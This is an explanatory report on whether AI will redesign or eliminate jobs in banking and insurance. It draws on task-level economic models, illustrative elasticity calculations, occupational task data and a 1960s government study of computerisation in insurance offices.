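# Will AI redesign jobs in banking and insurance or eliminate them? The evidence on task-level automation

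## The claim, and how work in banks and insurers divides into tasks

Banks and insurers gather information about borrowers, drivers and companies to decide whom to lend to, what to charge and what to pay out. The US finance and insurance sector employed about 6.7 million people at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Algorithms have been used for credit scoring and fraud detection for decades, as Sisodia (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, is newer. It can work directly on the filings, emails, meeting notes and policy documents that take up much of a junior employee's day.

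Few people in the industry doubt that AI will change the work. They disagree about how many people will still be doing it.

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as reading a claim form or phoning a customer. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. Augmentation means that a person still does the task, but faster or better with a machine's help. Job redesign comes afterwards, when managers regroup the tasks left to people into different jobs. The firm may or may not change the number of people it employs.

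### The redesign claim

*Hybrid jobs*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, states the redesign claim with little hedging: AI "is not destroying jobs in finance, it is rewriting them." Models can already read earnings reports, classify regulatory filings, flag suspicious transactions and suggest investments. An analyst therefore spends less of the day writing reports and more of it checking reports written by a model, and the most valuable employee is the one who can tell when the model is wrong.

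Brookings gives two main reasons why automation would stop there. Experienced staff have tacit knowledge, built up over years and never written down, that a model trained on documents cannot easily learn. Customers may also resist decisions made by a model alone, especially about their investments. The use of models also creates new jobs, such as auditing automated decisions. Brookings' main example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that laid off 700 people and later rehired for supervisory roles.

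Sisodia's account is more careful and easier to test. It splits finance work into five layers: retrieving material, transforming it (summaries, drafts, code), analysing it, recommending a course of action, and owning the decision. AI is strongest in the first two layers and is improving quickly in the middle, while accountability for the decision is the hardest part to hand over. In a 2024 survey that Sisodia cites, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, 55 per cent of the AI uses that financial firms reported involved some automated decision-making and only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old, and banks have since begun to use AI agents (models that carry out several steps of a job with software tools), so the 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many uses could become fully autonomous.

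The claim is strongest when it includes growth. If a first draft takes minutes, a bank can analyse more companies and serve more customers with the people it has. *Bankerna varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Accenture is among those who think AI could make banks grow. Headcounts in late 2025 gave this view some support. *AI is reshaping banking—but not causing a jobs wipeout* (Estrada, 2025) reports that Bank of America employed only four fewer people than a year earlier. Some insiders go further. *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs* (Crosman, 2026) quotes Kristin Milchanowski, chief AI and data officer of the Canadian bank BMO, in its headline.

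Yet the claim is usually about what jobs will contain, and it leaves open how many there will be. Brookings itself writes of "a narrowing workforce". Paul Thwaite, chief executive of the British bank NatWest, said in June 2026 that AI would change the bank's workforce but did not say whether it would shrink, according to PYMNTS's *NatWest CEO Says AI Will Take Over Some Existing Banking Roles* (2026).

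### The opposing claim

Opponents can accept nearly all of this and still expect far fewer jobs. Charlie Scharf, chief executive of the American bank Wells Fargo, holds both views. In December 2025 he said that AI would not fully replace people but offered a chance to reshape how they do their tasks, as Biswas and Nguyen reported for Reuters. At the same event he called AI's possible effect on headcount extremely significant, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Wells Fargo Expects More Job Cuts, Will Roll Out AI Gradually*. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo CEO Envisions AI Influencing Staffing Decisions* lists the areas where he has said the bank could manage with fewer workers: compliance and legal work, call centres, the pitch books that investment bankers use to win clients, and credit memos, which make the written case for granting a loan.

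Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst spends ten hours on each credit memo, six gathering figures and drafting, and four judging the borrower and defending the recommendation. Software cuts the six hours to one, but checking its draft adds an hour, so each memo now takes six hours in total. Every analyst has the richer, more judgement-heavy job that Brookings describes, but sixty analysts can now do the work of a hundred. To keep all hundred busy, the bank would have to find enough borrowers for two-thirds more memos.

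A bank needs someone to answer for each loan, but one person can answer for many loans, and for more of them once there is less paperwork. The need for accountability therefore does not determine whether jobs are redesigned or eliminated either. There must be a limit to how many loans one person can answer for, since an officer who signs two hundred files a day is not exercising much judgement, but nobody has established what it is.

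Training is another weak point in the redesign claim. The claim assumes there will be people with enough experience to catch a model's mistakes, but today's experienced staff learned by doing the simple work that models now do. Sisodia calls this the AI apprenticeship paradox. A firm that hires fewer beginners saves money now but may not have enough competent checkers in ten years.

The opposing claim also has a weakness, because it is hard to tell how many job cuts AI has caused. Scharf expected a smaller staff in 2026 "even pre-artificial intelligence", and firms that cut jobs while installing AI are often cutting costs for other reasons too.

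### Front, middle and back office

Bankers sort their work by how close it is to the customer. *Key functions*, a guide from the Hong Kong Institute of Bankers (HKIB), divides it into front, middle and back offices. The front office deals with customers and brings in revenue through branches, lending sales, financial advice and trading. The middle office supports it with functions such as risk management and legal and regulatory compliance. The back office, which has no contact with customers, processes loans, settles trades and runs support functions such as IT and personnel.

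A mortgage passes through the front, back and middle offices. A front-office loan officer meets the applicant. Back-office clerks contact credit bureaus and employers, check the value of the collateral, file the records and schedule the closing, according to the task list in VAView's *Loan Interviewers and Clerks*. Middle-office risk and compliance staff set the limits everyone else works within.

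The American lending industry employed 326,730 tellers, 234,640 loan officers, 158,620 customer service representatives, and 137,900 loan interviewers and clerks in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Credit Intermediation and Related Activities*. That is about six clerks for every ten loan officers, and most of the clerks' listed tasks consist of fetching, checking and filing. A bank could automate most of what the clerks do while leaving its officers' jobs intact or improving them, and someone who looked only at the officers would call that augmentation.

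Insurers have similar divisions, but claims adjusters, who investigate claims and decide what the insurer pays, do not fit neatly into any of them because they both visit customers' damaged houses and keep the files.

### Two jobs, task by task

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* describes how several workers handle a property claim. The adjuster interviews the claimant and any witnesses, inspects the damage, reads police reports and consults engineers or doctors where needed. For a car, an appraiser estimates the cost of repair. The adjuster writes a report, and an examiner reviews it. If the examiner approves, the adjuster negotiates a settlement with the policyholder. If the claim looks fraudulent, it goes to an investigator, who may watch the claimant covertly. Software can already assess photographs of damage and estimate a payment,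 which covers much of the appraiser's work but little of the negotiation.

A loan officer finds or receives an applicant, explains the options, and collects and verifies financial documents. The next step is underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend to (or insure) someone, and on what terms. At most firms, software produces a recommendation, and the officer reviews it and decides. For simple consumer loans, underwriting "may be fully automated", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers*, but the officer still guides the applicant through the process. The loan officer's job has remained even where software has taken over what looks like its core.

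The US Labor Department's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, breaks both jobs down further, listing 29 tasks under *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* and 30 under *Loan Officers*. The table sorts some of these tasks by Sisodia's layers, with a last row for work that the layers do not capture. The sorting is rough, and some tasks could fit in two rows.

| Layer | Claims adjuster | Loan officer |
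|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Collect police reports, medical records and bills | Obtain credit histories and financial statements |
| Transform | Enter payments and new claims in the system; maintain files | Compute payment schedules; update loan files |
| Analyse | Check whether the policy covers the loss; estimate damage | Assess the applicant's finances, credit and property |
| Recommend | Advise how much money to set aside for a claim; report findings | Match the borrower to a type of loan; refer large loans to management |
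| Own the decision | Pay claims within a set authority | Approve loans within set limits |
| Deal with people and places | Inspect property; interview witnesses; negotiate; attend trials | Meet applicants; find new borrowers; handle complaints; agree repayment plans |

Both jobs have tasks in every row, which is the best argument against expecting either to disappear soon. The work in the last row is also demanding, since 46 per cent of the claims staff the Labor Department surveyed face conflict every day. But the lists don't give the hours each task takes, so a row with many tasks may fill only a small part of the week. The claims list also rests on a 2022 survey of job holders, according to O*NET OnLine's *Updates*, so it describes the job roughly as it was before generative AI reached offices.

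### Three outcomes, and why a title can outlive its holders

Automating some of these tasks can have three outcomes. The employer may redesign the job and keep the same headcount, so that the hundred analysts write more memos or better ones. It may redesign the job and cut staff, so that sixty analysts remain under the old job title. Or it may eliminate the job because too few tasks remain to fill anyone's day, and give the remaining tasks to someone else.

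Whether automation appears to redesign jobs or eliminate them depends on whether one counts total staff or individual posts. Bill Winters, chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, said in Hong Kong on 3 November 2026 that it had about 100,000 staff, the same as when he joined 11 years earlier. In between, the bank had automated away some 25,000 jobs and replaced them with others, as 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026) reported. By total headcount, this is redesign, but some 25,000 posts disappeared, and the total does not show how many of the people in them moved into the new ones.

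Wells Fargo's staff fell from about 275,000 in late 2019 to about 201,000, according to ESG Dive. Chief executive Charlie Scharf wanted to make as many of these cuts as possible by not replacing people who left. AI cannot explain most of the decline, because it began three years before ChatGPT appeared and the bank also sold a couple of businesses during this period.

Attrition is one reason that job titles survive even as jobs disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 389,700 claims adjusters, appraisers, examiners and investigators in 2025 and projects a fall of 6 per cent by 2035. It still expects 21,600 openings a year, about 5.5 per cent of the workforce, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If insurers filled none of those vacancies, more than 40 per cent of the jobs would be gone in a decade without any dismissals, and the occupation would still appear in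 the official handbook. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that some banks are already freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI.

Job titles also cover more than one job. The Labor Department's category of loan officer includes mortgage agents, loan underwriters, collection analysts and payday lenders. Underwriters who only verify documents and run the software could disappear while total employment in the category held steady because lenders hired more mortgage salespeople.

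A job title lasts as long as somebody has to do its hardest remaining task. If software prepares the files, a few experienced people may be enough to handle the difficult claims or the wealthiest clients. HSBC plans to cut its British wealth advisers by a reported 70 per cent (Cameron, 2026, *AI is coming for bankers*), and the remaining 30 per cent will presumably keep the title.

### What each kind of evidence can show

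No single kind of evidence can both distinguish the three outcomes and identify AI as the cause. Economic theory describes the conditions under which automating a task lowers employment, but researchers still have to check whether those conditions hold in banking. A case study can show how managers regrouped tasks and what happened to the staff, but only at one firm. Long employment records cover a whole occupation, but mergers, recessions and branch closures affect employment as well as automation. An exposure score estimates the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, so it mixes automation with augmentation and does not forecast job loss. An experiment that gives a tool to some workers and not others is the best way to learn whether the tool makes people faster or more accurate, but it usually ends before the employer decides what to do with the saved time. Company reports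 establish what a bank has installed and how its managers describe it, and Sisodia rightly declines to treat them as independent proof of productivity. Payroll data come closest to answering the question because they record who joined and who left, often by age and occupation, but attributing changes to AI requires a good comparison group. The date of all this evidence matters too. A test of a 2023 model probably understates what AI can do in late 2026, while an impressive demonstration may overstate what banks have put into daily use.

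## When automating a task costs jobs and when it does not

Machines seldom replace a whole occupation at once, so economists who study automation usually start with tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a model that much later work builds on. A firm makes its product by completing many tasks, and it gives each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. When a machine becomes cheaper for a task, the firm moves that task away from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. Each loan or claim then needs less labour, and a smaller share of the income from it goes to wages.

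The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Automation lowers production costs, so the firm can cut its price, sell more, and hire people for the tasks machines still do badly. Customers may also spend what they save on something else, which creates jobs in other industries, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*, a research review. Those jobs count toward national employment, but they do not keep an insurer's adjusters employed.

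New tasks, such as auditing an AI system's decisions, can also bring work back to people. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation can raise or lower it, but new tasks may not arrive in time. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to industry data and attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

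Automation that saves a little money can be worse for employment than automation that saves a lot. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a clerk displaces as many clerks as a very cheap one, but it hardly lowers the price of the service, so it brings in few new customers.

### A claim that takes an hour

In an invented example, an adjuster spends 60 minutes on a claim, 24 of them on documents. AI removes 80 per cent of the document time, or 19.2 minutes, so the claim now takes 40.8 minutes, 0.68 of the old time. If the adjuster's labour makes up half the cost of handling a claim, and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84 of its old level.

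How many more claims the firm then handles depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Sales grow by a factor of 0.84^(−e). Employment is labour per claim multiplied by the number of claims, so relative to its old level it is:

Employment = 0.68 × 0.84^(−e)

For a firm that starts with 100 adjusters and 100 claims, the results are as follows.

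| Elasticity of demand (e) | Claims handled | Adjusters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 74 |
| 1 | 119 | 81 |
| 2 | 142 | 96 |
| 2.2 | 147 | 100 |
| 3 | 169 | 115 |

The firm keeps all its adjusters only if e is about 2.2, which is ln 0.68 ÷ ln 0.84. The assumed speed-up, 47 per cent more claims an hour for each adjuster, is large but plausible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, all with models from 2025 or earlier.

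*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the usual, more optimistic rule that employment rises if the price elasticity of demand (e) is above one and falls if it is below one. In its example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs, but if lower prices increase sales enough, the firm hires.

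The rule of one holds only when labour is the whole cost of the product. In the claims example labour is half the cost, so a 32 per cent saving in labour cuts the price by just 16 per cent, and demand has to respond more than twice as strongly to keep the same number of jobs. The break-even elasticity would be about 1.3 if labour were 80 per cent of the cost, and about 4.6 if it were 25 per cent. Banks and insurers have large non-staff costs, such as software, interest on deposits and the losses they cover, so the rule of one is too optimistic for much of finance.

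*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said at a financial services event in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic, output has to rise tenfold for everyone to stay employed that way, at the same hours and with the same care over each case. If labour is half of cost, that requires a demand elasticity of almost 4.

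The formula also assumes that wages stay the same, the software is free and customers get the whole saving. If the software costs half of what it saves, or the firm keeps half of the saving as profit, the price falls only to 0.92 and the break-even elasticity rises to 4.6. If the firm keeps the whole saving, the price stays the same and the firm needs 68 adjusters, however price-sensitive its customers are.

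### Where cheaper service could bring in customers

According to The Argument, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. Reliable elasticities for individual financial services would be a useful part of it. Without them, analysts have to reason from how people buy each service.

Insurance claims are the hardest case for the view that AI will redesign jobs rather than eliminate them. Cheaper handling has little effect on the number of claims, which depends largely on accidents, storms and burglaries. Customers also buy policies, not claims handling, and most of a premium pays for losses. The 50 per cent labour share in the example might suit a contractor that handles claims for insurers. For an insurer, if claims labour is 5 per cent of the premium, saving 32 per cent of that labour cuts the premium by 1.6 per cent, and keeping every adjuster would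 take an unrealistic demand elasticity of about 24. Demand could still grow a little if cheaper handling made it worthwhile to insure small things, such as phones or delayed flights, or if people filed minor claims that they now let go. But the sensible forecast is close to 68 adjusters, or the low 70s, unless insurers use the saved time in some other way.

Payments are different because many customers pay nothing directly for a transfer or card purchase, so the bank has no price to cut. The number of payments may well keep growing as people buy more online and split bills into smaller transfers, but software already handles ordinary payments with almost no labour. The remaining staff handle exceptions such as disputed charges, fraud alerts and possible sanctions breaches. Their numbers depend on how many exceptions each million payments produces and how many of those AI can close. Growth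 in payments protects their jobs only if it outpaces this automation.

Financial advice has more room to grow. Many people with modest savings go without an adviser because the fee would take too much of their return. An adviser's time is a large part of the cost, so the break-even elasticity might be nearer 1.3 than 2.2, and a big fall in fees could bring in enough clients to preserve advisers' jobs. But the formula applies only if human advisers serve the new clients. Some clients may prefer a robo-adviser, which is software that builds and manages a customer's investments automatically, and others may ask a chatbot. The market for advice could then double while the number of advisers fell. HSBC reportedly plans to cut the number of its British wealth advisers by 70 per cent, which suggests it does not expect to need more of them.

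Small business loans come closest to the optimistic story. Assessing a loan costs roughly the same whatever its size. If the assessment costs $600 (another invented figure), it comes to 12 per cent of a $5,000 loan and 0.12 per cent of a $500,000 loan, so lenders turn away small borrowers who would repay. Cheaper assessment would let them lend to some of these borrowers, much as cheaper branches led American banks to open more branches after cash machines spread. But the 16 per cent saving in the claims example would only cut the assessment to $504, still about 10 per cent of the small loan. A lender that wants to make small loans probably has to automate nearly the whole assessment, and then the extra loans bring little extra work for loan officers.

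### Using the saved time to do better work

A firm can spend the time it saves on other work instead of cutting staff. If the insurer spends all 19.2 saved minutes on more inspections, interviews and negotiation, each claim still takes an hour and all 100 adjusters stay, even when e is zero. If it spends half the saved time this way, a claim takes 50.4 minutes and the insurer needs 84 adjusters.

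If an adjuster costs $40 an hour (an invented figure), 19.2 minutes of extra care cost $12.80. On an average claim of $5,000, the insurer recovers that cost if the extra care reduces mistaken or fraudulent payments by about a quarter of one per cent of the claim's value. The cost seems easy to justify for the first few minutes and harder for the last few. This calculation counts only the insurer's savings. An insurer could use the time to contest claims more aggressively, which policyholders might not consider an improvement.

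*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives a reason why the extra time could be very valuable. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, every step has to go well and the qualities of the steps are multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the product. The tasks are complements, which means that better or cheaper work on some of them makes the others more valuable.

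Imas gives a worker h hours for n tasks and sets the quality of each task at a times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of these qualities, so it is (ah/n)^n when the hours are split evenly. If the firm automates k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend more time on the rest, and output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k). If the hour-long claim consists of five 12-minute tasks, each done at a quality of 1, and a machine takes over the two that are paperwork, the other three get 20 minutes each and their quality rises to 1.67. The product of those three is 4.63, so output rises if θ² × 4.63 is above 1, which means the machine has to do the paperwork more than about 46% as well as the adjuster did.

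That is surely too generous, because a 20-minute interview is not two-thirds better than a 12-minute one. The direction of the effect is still believable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

But insurers won't necessarily employ more adjusters when each one becomes more valuable. The number of claims still limits how many they need, and in the O-ring model, employment depends on demand.

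The protection can also end suddenly. Imas compares two jobs in which automating one more task costs a firm $10 million. In the first, 19 other tasks would still need a person, while in the second this is the last task, so automating it saves the whole salary. The firm has a much stronger reason to automate in the second case, so jobs built around a few tasks are the most at risk, even if their exposure scores are moderate. A reader who commented on Imas's essay concluded that office workers might grow more valuable until their last few tasks are automated, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. Loan clerks, whose listed tasks are mostly fetching, checking and filing, are nearer to that point than loan officers.

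### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation on employment and pay depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that workers must be able to do every task in their occupation that a machine does not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. If automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the harder job that remains, and pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, employment grows and pay falls.

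Computers took over routine work from two groups of American clerks, with opposite effects on employment and pay. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly the easier tasks and kept the problem-solving. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder tasks, such as computing prices and checking goods against specifications, and kept counting and shelving. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations when they compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using the rarity of the words in each description to measure expertise. Occupations that lost tasks also tended to shrink, whatever the difficulty of those tasks.

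So a bookkeeper could have a better job at better pay even though the occupation had lost almost a third of its workers. People who argue that automation redesigns jobs describe the better work and pay, while their opponents describe the lost jobs.

The reason employment shrank is less certain. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline to a shortage of qualified people, and their model assumes a demand elasticity above one. They acknowledge in a footnote that bookkeeping may have shrunk because firms needed only a limited amount of it. That explanation is the more natural one for an insurance claims department. It also weakens the expectation that employment will grow when hard tasks are automated, because lower pay creates many new jobs only if customers buy more when prices fall.

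AI removes the easy tasks from some finance jobs and the hard tasks from others. An insurance adjuster who no longer reads files spends more time on disputed facts and angry claimants, so the theory implies higher pay and fewer adjusters. Estimating the repair is the skilled part of a car appraiser's job, so software that estimates from photographs leaves a job that almost anyone can learn. Automated underwriting has a similar effect on loan officers who make simple consumer loans, leaving them mainly to guide applicants through the process.

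AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and simulate its effects on the American labour market. In their simulation, the number of financial clerks falls sharply. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls the most, because easier jobs attract more applicants. Their wage forecasts depend heavily on the assumptions. Average wages rise 28 per cent in the middle scenario, but only 0.3 per cent once the model includes the cost of learning to use AI.

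### Jobs that are hard to take apart

This assumes that a firm can separate one task from the rest of a job, which it sometimes cannot do cheaply. For example, a summary of medical records may leave out a detail that would have made an adjuster doubt the claimant's story. If the adjuster has to read the records anyway, the saving is much smaller than 80 per cent.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models how AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of separating its tasks. In a strong bundle, where separation is expensive, AI helps the worker, who keeps the job. In a weak bundle, the firm gives one task to AI and leaves the worker a narrower job, and employment falls once demand is inelastic enough. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Garicano, says tasks stay bundled when they must be done at the same time, when knowledge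 from one helps with another, or when a manager can measure their results only jointly. Garicano sees unbundling as the real threat to workers. Routine document checks for a mortgage, which clerks already do separately from the loan officer, look like a weak bundle, while a disputed injury claim looks like a strong one.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to do consecutive steps and is used less in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. If a claims file goes from police report to data entry to coverage check, software can do all three steps and a person can check the work once at the end. If a phone call interrupts each step, every handover between software and person takes time.

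Firms can rearrange the steps, but that takes much longer than installing software. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce. Mechanical switching existed in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s. The whole change took nearly a century because almost every other part of the business depended on the operators. This dependence delayed automation but did not save the operators' jobs in the end.

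Once a firm redraws its jobs, it can regroup the tasks in several ways. Gans describes a hospital where AI has begun to read scans. The hospital could have one clinician both see patients and supervise the model, or it could split this work between two specialists. Gans expects job boundaries in finance to move quickly as firms separate oversight, client contact and technical work. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also by Gans, a strong bundle of tasks can protect the senior job while eliminating the junior role that used to do the automated task. Loan officers could keep their jobs in this way while their clerks lose theirs. People who keep their jobs may still gain or lose a lot. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find large and uneven effects on earnings from changes in job content alone. A loan officer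 who was good with figures but awkward with people would lose out if the job shifted toward client contact.

### If AI takes the remaining tasks too

Every argument for redesign depends on some tasks staying with people. The main objection is that AI keeps improving and may take over those tasks and any new ones. Auditing a model's decisions, for example, is mostly reading and comparing, which models do well. In the claims example, a second round of automation as large as the first would leave 46 adjusters out of 100 at zero elasticity, and a third would leave 31.

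*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the objection to an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Such an economy automates every task that is essential for growth. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Some inessential work may stay with people because, as Fortune (2026) explains the argument, it is not important enough to be worth replacing. Deciding which companies get capital is probably essential to growth, so this exception probably wouldn't protect the bankers who do it, but it may cover insurance work such as sitting with a family after a house fire.

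The usual argument that jobs will remain is that some work depends on who does it. In a talk summarised by Markus' Academy, Garicano argues that AI cannot hold authority. People share private information only with someone they trust. Somebody has to be liable when an agent breaks a contract. And people who cannot tell whether a decision was right judge whether the process was fair, which applies very well to refused claims and loans. New work may also keep appearing. *What makes new work different from more work?*, an MIT Stone Center summary of research on the United States, describes new kinds of work that pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise.

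These are good reasons to expect some people to remain, but weaker reasons to expect many, since one person can be accountable for many files. The premium on new work also partly reflects scarcity, so it does not mean there will be jobs for everyone who used to process documents.

The slow pace of automation protects workers better. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns from data that production generates. Even where everything is eventually automated in the model, the share of tasks that people do shrinks along a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. The decline might outlast a bank clerk's whole career. A single task can still pass abruptly from a person to AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the full cost of using a person or an AI agent for a given task,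 including the risks of errors, regulatory breaches and damage to reputation. A bank may keep a person on a task for years because a mistake would be expensive, then hand the task over entirely once the AI agent's error rate falls far enough to make it the cheaper option.

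## Earlier automation inside firms: insurance offices and a check-processing bank

Bank tellers, whose job survived the cash machine, are the usual example of earlier automation in finance. Insurance clerks' work was closer to what AI now does, because they spent their days reading, copying and filing documents. Insurers were also among the first American businesses to buy computers. Two insurers had a computer in 1954, and by the end of 1963 at least 226 had installed one or were about to.

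Some observers in the 1950s and 1960s feared that computers would put huge numbers of people out of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Congress held hearings, a presidential commission investigated, and the bureau began its own studies. The most relevant to finance is *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry* (1966).

The bureau's study is based on two mail surveys and on staff interviews with executives at 13 companies. In spring 1963 the bureau wrote to the presidents of 423 insurers, including every one with an office of at least 250 people, and 410 replied. Together they employed 89 per cent of the industry's workers. Late that year it sent a longer questionnaire to the 305 companies that had a computer, had ordered one or rented time on one. Four in five answered, and 206 of those already had a computer. The evidence is broad but comes almost entirely from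 management.

### What the computers did first

Life insurers most often used computers to bill and record premiums. Large numbers of clerks had done this work, using files on a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of policies. An agent's commission depends on the same policy record, so the computer could calculate it while preparing the bill. Property insurers also used computers for premiums and to calculate reserves, the money set aside for future claims. Underwriting was among the least common uses for both.

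Some companies began by computerising work that employed few people. One large life insurer started with actuarial analysis and mortality studies, because experiments there would not disrupt service to customers. It then moved on to billing, premium accounts, dividends and commissions. A car insurer computerised its claims mainly to learn which applicants to reject, not to save clerks' time.

The life insurer at first kept four separate computer files for its four billing and payment jobs, then merged them into one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics thought that such mergers might save far more clerical labour than the computer did. One company had scattered the record of each policy across 14 files in different departments, so a single change often required 14 corrections. An official at another company said that the clerks who knew only loans or only dividends disappeared after the files were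 merged, along with many of their supervisors, and that staff trained to handle the whole policy replaced them. But only 66 of the 226 companies had consolidated systems by 1963, and few of those had got the full benefit.

### Which jobs shrank

The bureau asked the 206 companies with computers what had happened to five groups of office staff. Tabulating-machine operators ran the equipment that sorted and counted punched cards, and keypunch operators typed the data onto the cards. The table gives the percentage of companies that reported each effect. The remaining companies did not answer.

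| Group of staff | Fewer | No change | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabulating-machine operators | 69.5 | 19.7 | 9.4 |
| Routine record clerks | 66.5 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Calculating-machine operators | 53.2 | 39.5 | 3.0 |
| Keypunch operators | 12.4 | 36.5 | 48.5 |
| Supervisors of these groups | 16.7 | 63.5 | 14.6 |

These figures count companies, so an insurer that lost three record clerks counts the same as one that lost three hundred.

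Few people lost their jobs as a direct result. The questionnaire did not ask about individuals, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics based this conclusion on interviews, earlier case studies and the trade press. Turnover among young women in clerical jobs was high, so companies could wait for people to leave. Business was growing, so there was usually other work for those who stayed.

The surveyed companies also created new jobs. Their computer departments employed about 600 people in 1954 and about 15,000 in January 1963, still only 4 per cent of office staff. Companies filled 72 per cent of these jobs from within. The share was about 90 per cent for supervisors and console operators but only 60 per cent for programmers. That breakdown comes from just 35 companies, though they employed nearly half of the computer staff in the survey.

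Men got most of the better new jobs. Women held 61 per cent of computer jobs but only 15 per cent of those in planning, systems analysis and programming. More than half of the tabulating-machine operators had been men, and some of them retrained as computer operators or programmers. The bureau presumed that the women who had run the same machines mostly moved to other office work.

Keypunching accounted for 37 per cent of the computer jobs, and women did almost all of it. It was already at risk, because two companies had installed optical scanners that read about 10,000 payment slips a day with two operators and no keypunching. Keypunching was the largest new occupation that computers brought to insurance offices. It existed because computers could not yet read documents, and some of it was disappearing within ten years.

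### A small effect on total staff

Office employment in the surveyed companies grew by about 32 per cent between 1954 and 1963. To find out how computers had affected that growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared companies that had at least five years' experience with computers to companies that had less.

| | Companies | 1954–57 | 1957–60 | 1960–63 | 1954–63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 54 | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 31.3% |
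| Less than five years | 127 | 10.7% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 35.0% |

Office staff growth at the experienced companies slowed from 4.2 per cent a year to 2.4 per cent, while at the others it stayed at about 3.4 per cent. If the experienced companies had grown as fast as the others in the last three years, they would have had about 222,000 office staff in January 1963 instead of 215,000. By this rough estimate, computers had reduced their office staff by about 3 per cent.

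Even the 3 per cent figure is uncertain. The early adopters were mostly large insurers, whose business may have been growing more slowly anyway, although the bureau had other information suggesting that this could not explain the whole gap. Some companies also hired temporary clerks to convert their records, which would have made employment growth look faster in the early years and slower afterwards.

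Company officials described much larger gains on single operations. One estimated that staff could process two or three times as much work on a particular operation as with the old punched-card equipment. But at the 17 life insurers with the longest experience, the number of policies per office employee fell by 3.1 per cent between 1956 and 1959, then rose by 2.1 per cent between 1959 and 1962. Policies are a crude measure of work, since group and individual policies take different amounts of it. Still, anyone who had applied the gain on one operation to the whole office would have badly misjudged staffing. Forecasters who multiply the time AI saves on a task by the number of people in the occupation risk the same mistake.

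### The forecast for 1975 and what followed

The bureau expected computers to have more effect in their second decade. It forecast that insurers' office staff would grow by only 5 to 10 per cent between 1965 and 1975, to between 700,000 and 735,000. Routine clerical jobs would fall sharply, while the number of jobs that required judgement or individual replies to policyholders would stay constant. The bureau was most concerned that young women leaving high school, who had relied on insurance offices for work in cities such as Hartford and Des Moines, would find fewer openings.

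The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technology and Labor in Five Industries* (1979) provides a partial check on the bureau's forecast. Insurers employed about 1.2 million people in 1978, up from 884,700 in 1964. Employment grew just over 2 per cent a year in that period, compared with 2.8 per cent in the decade before 1964. Growth slowed, as the bureau had predicted, but these totals include sales staff and managers, while the forecast covered only office employment.

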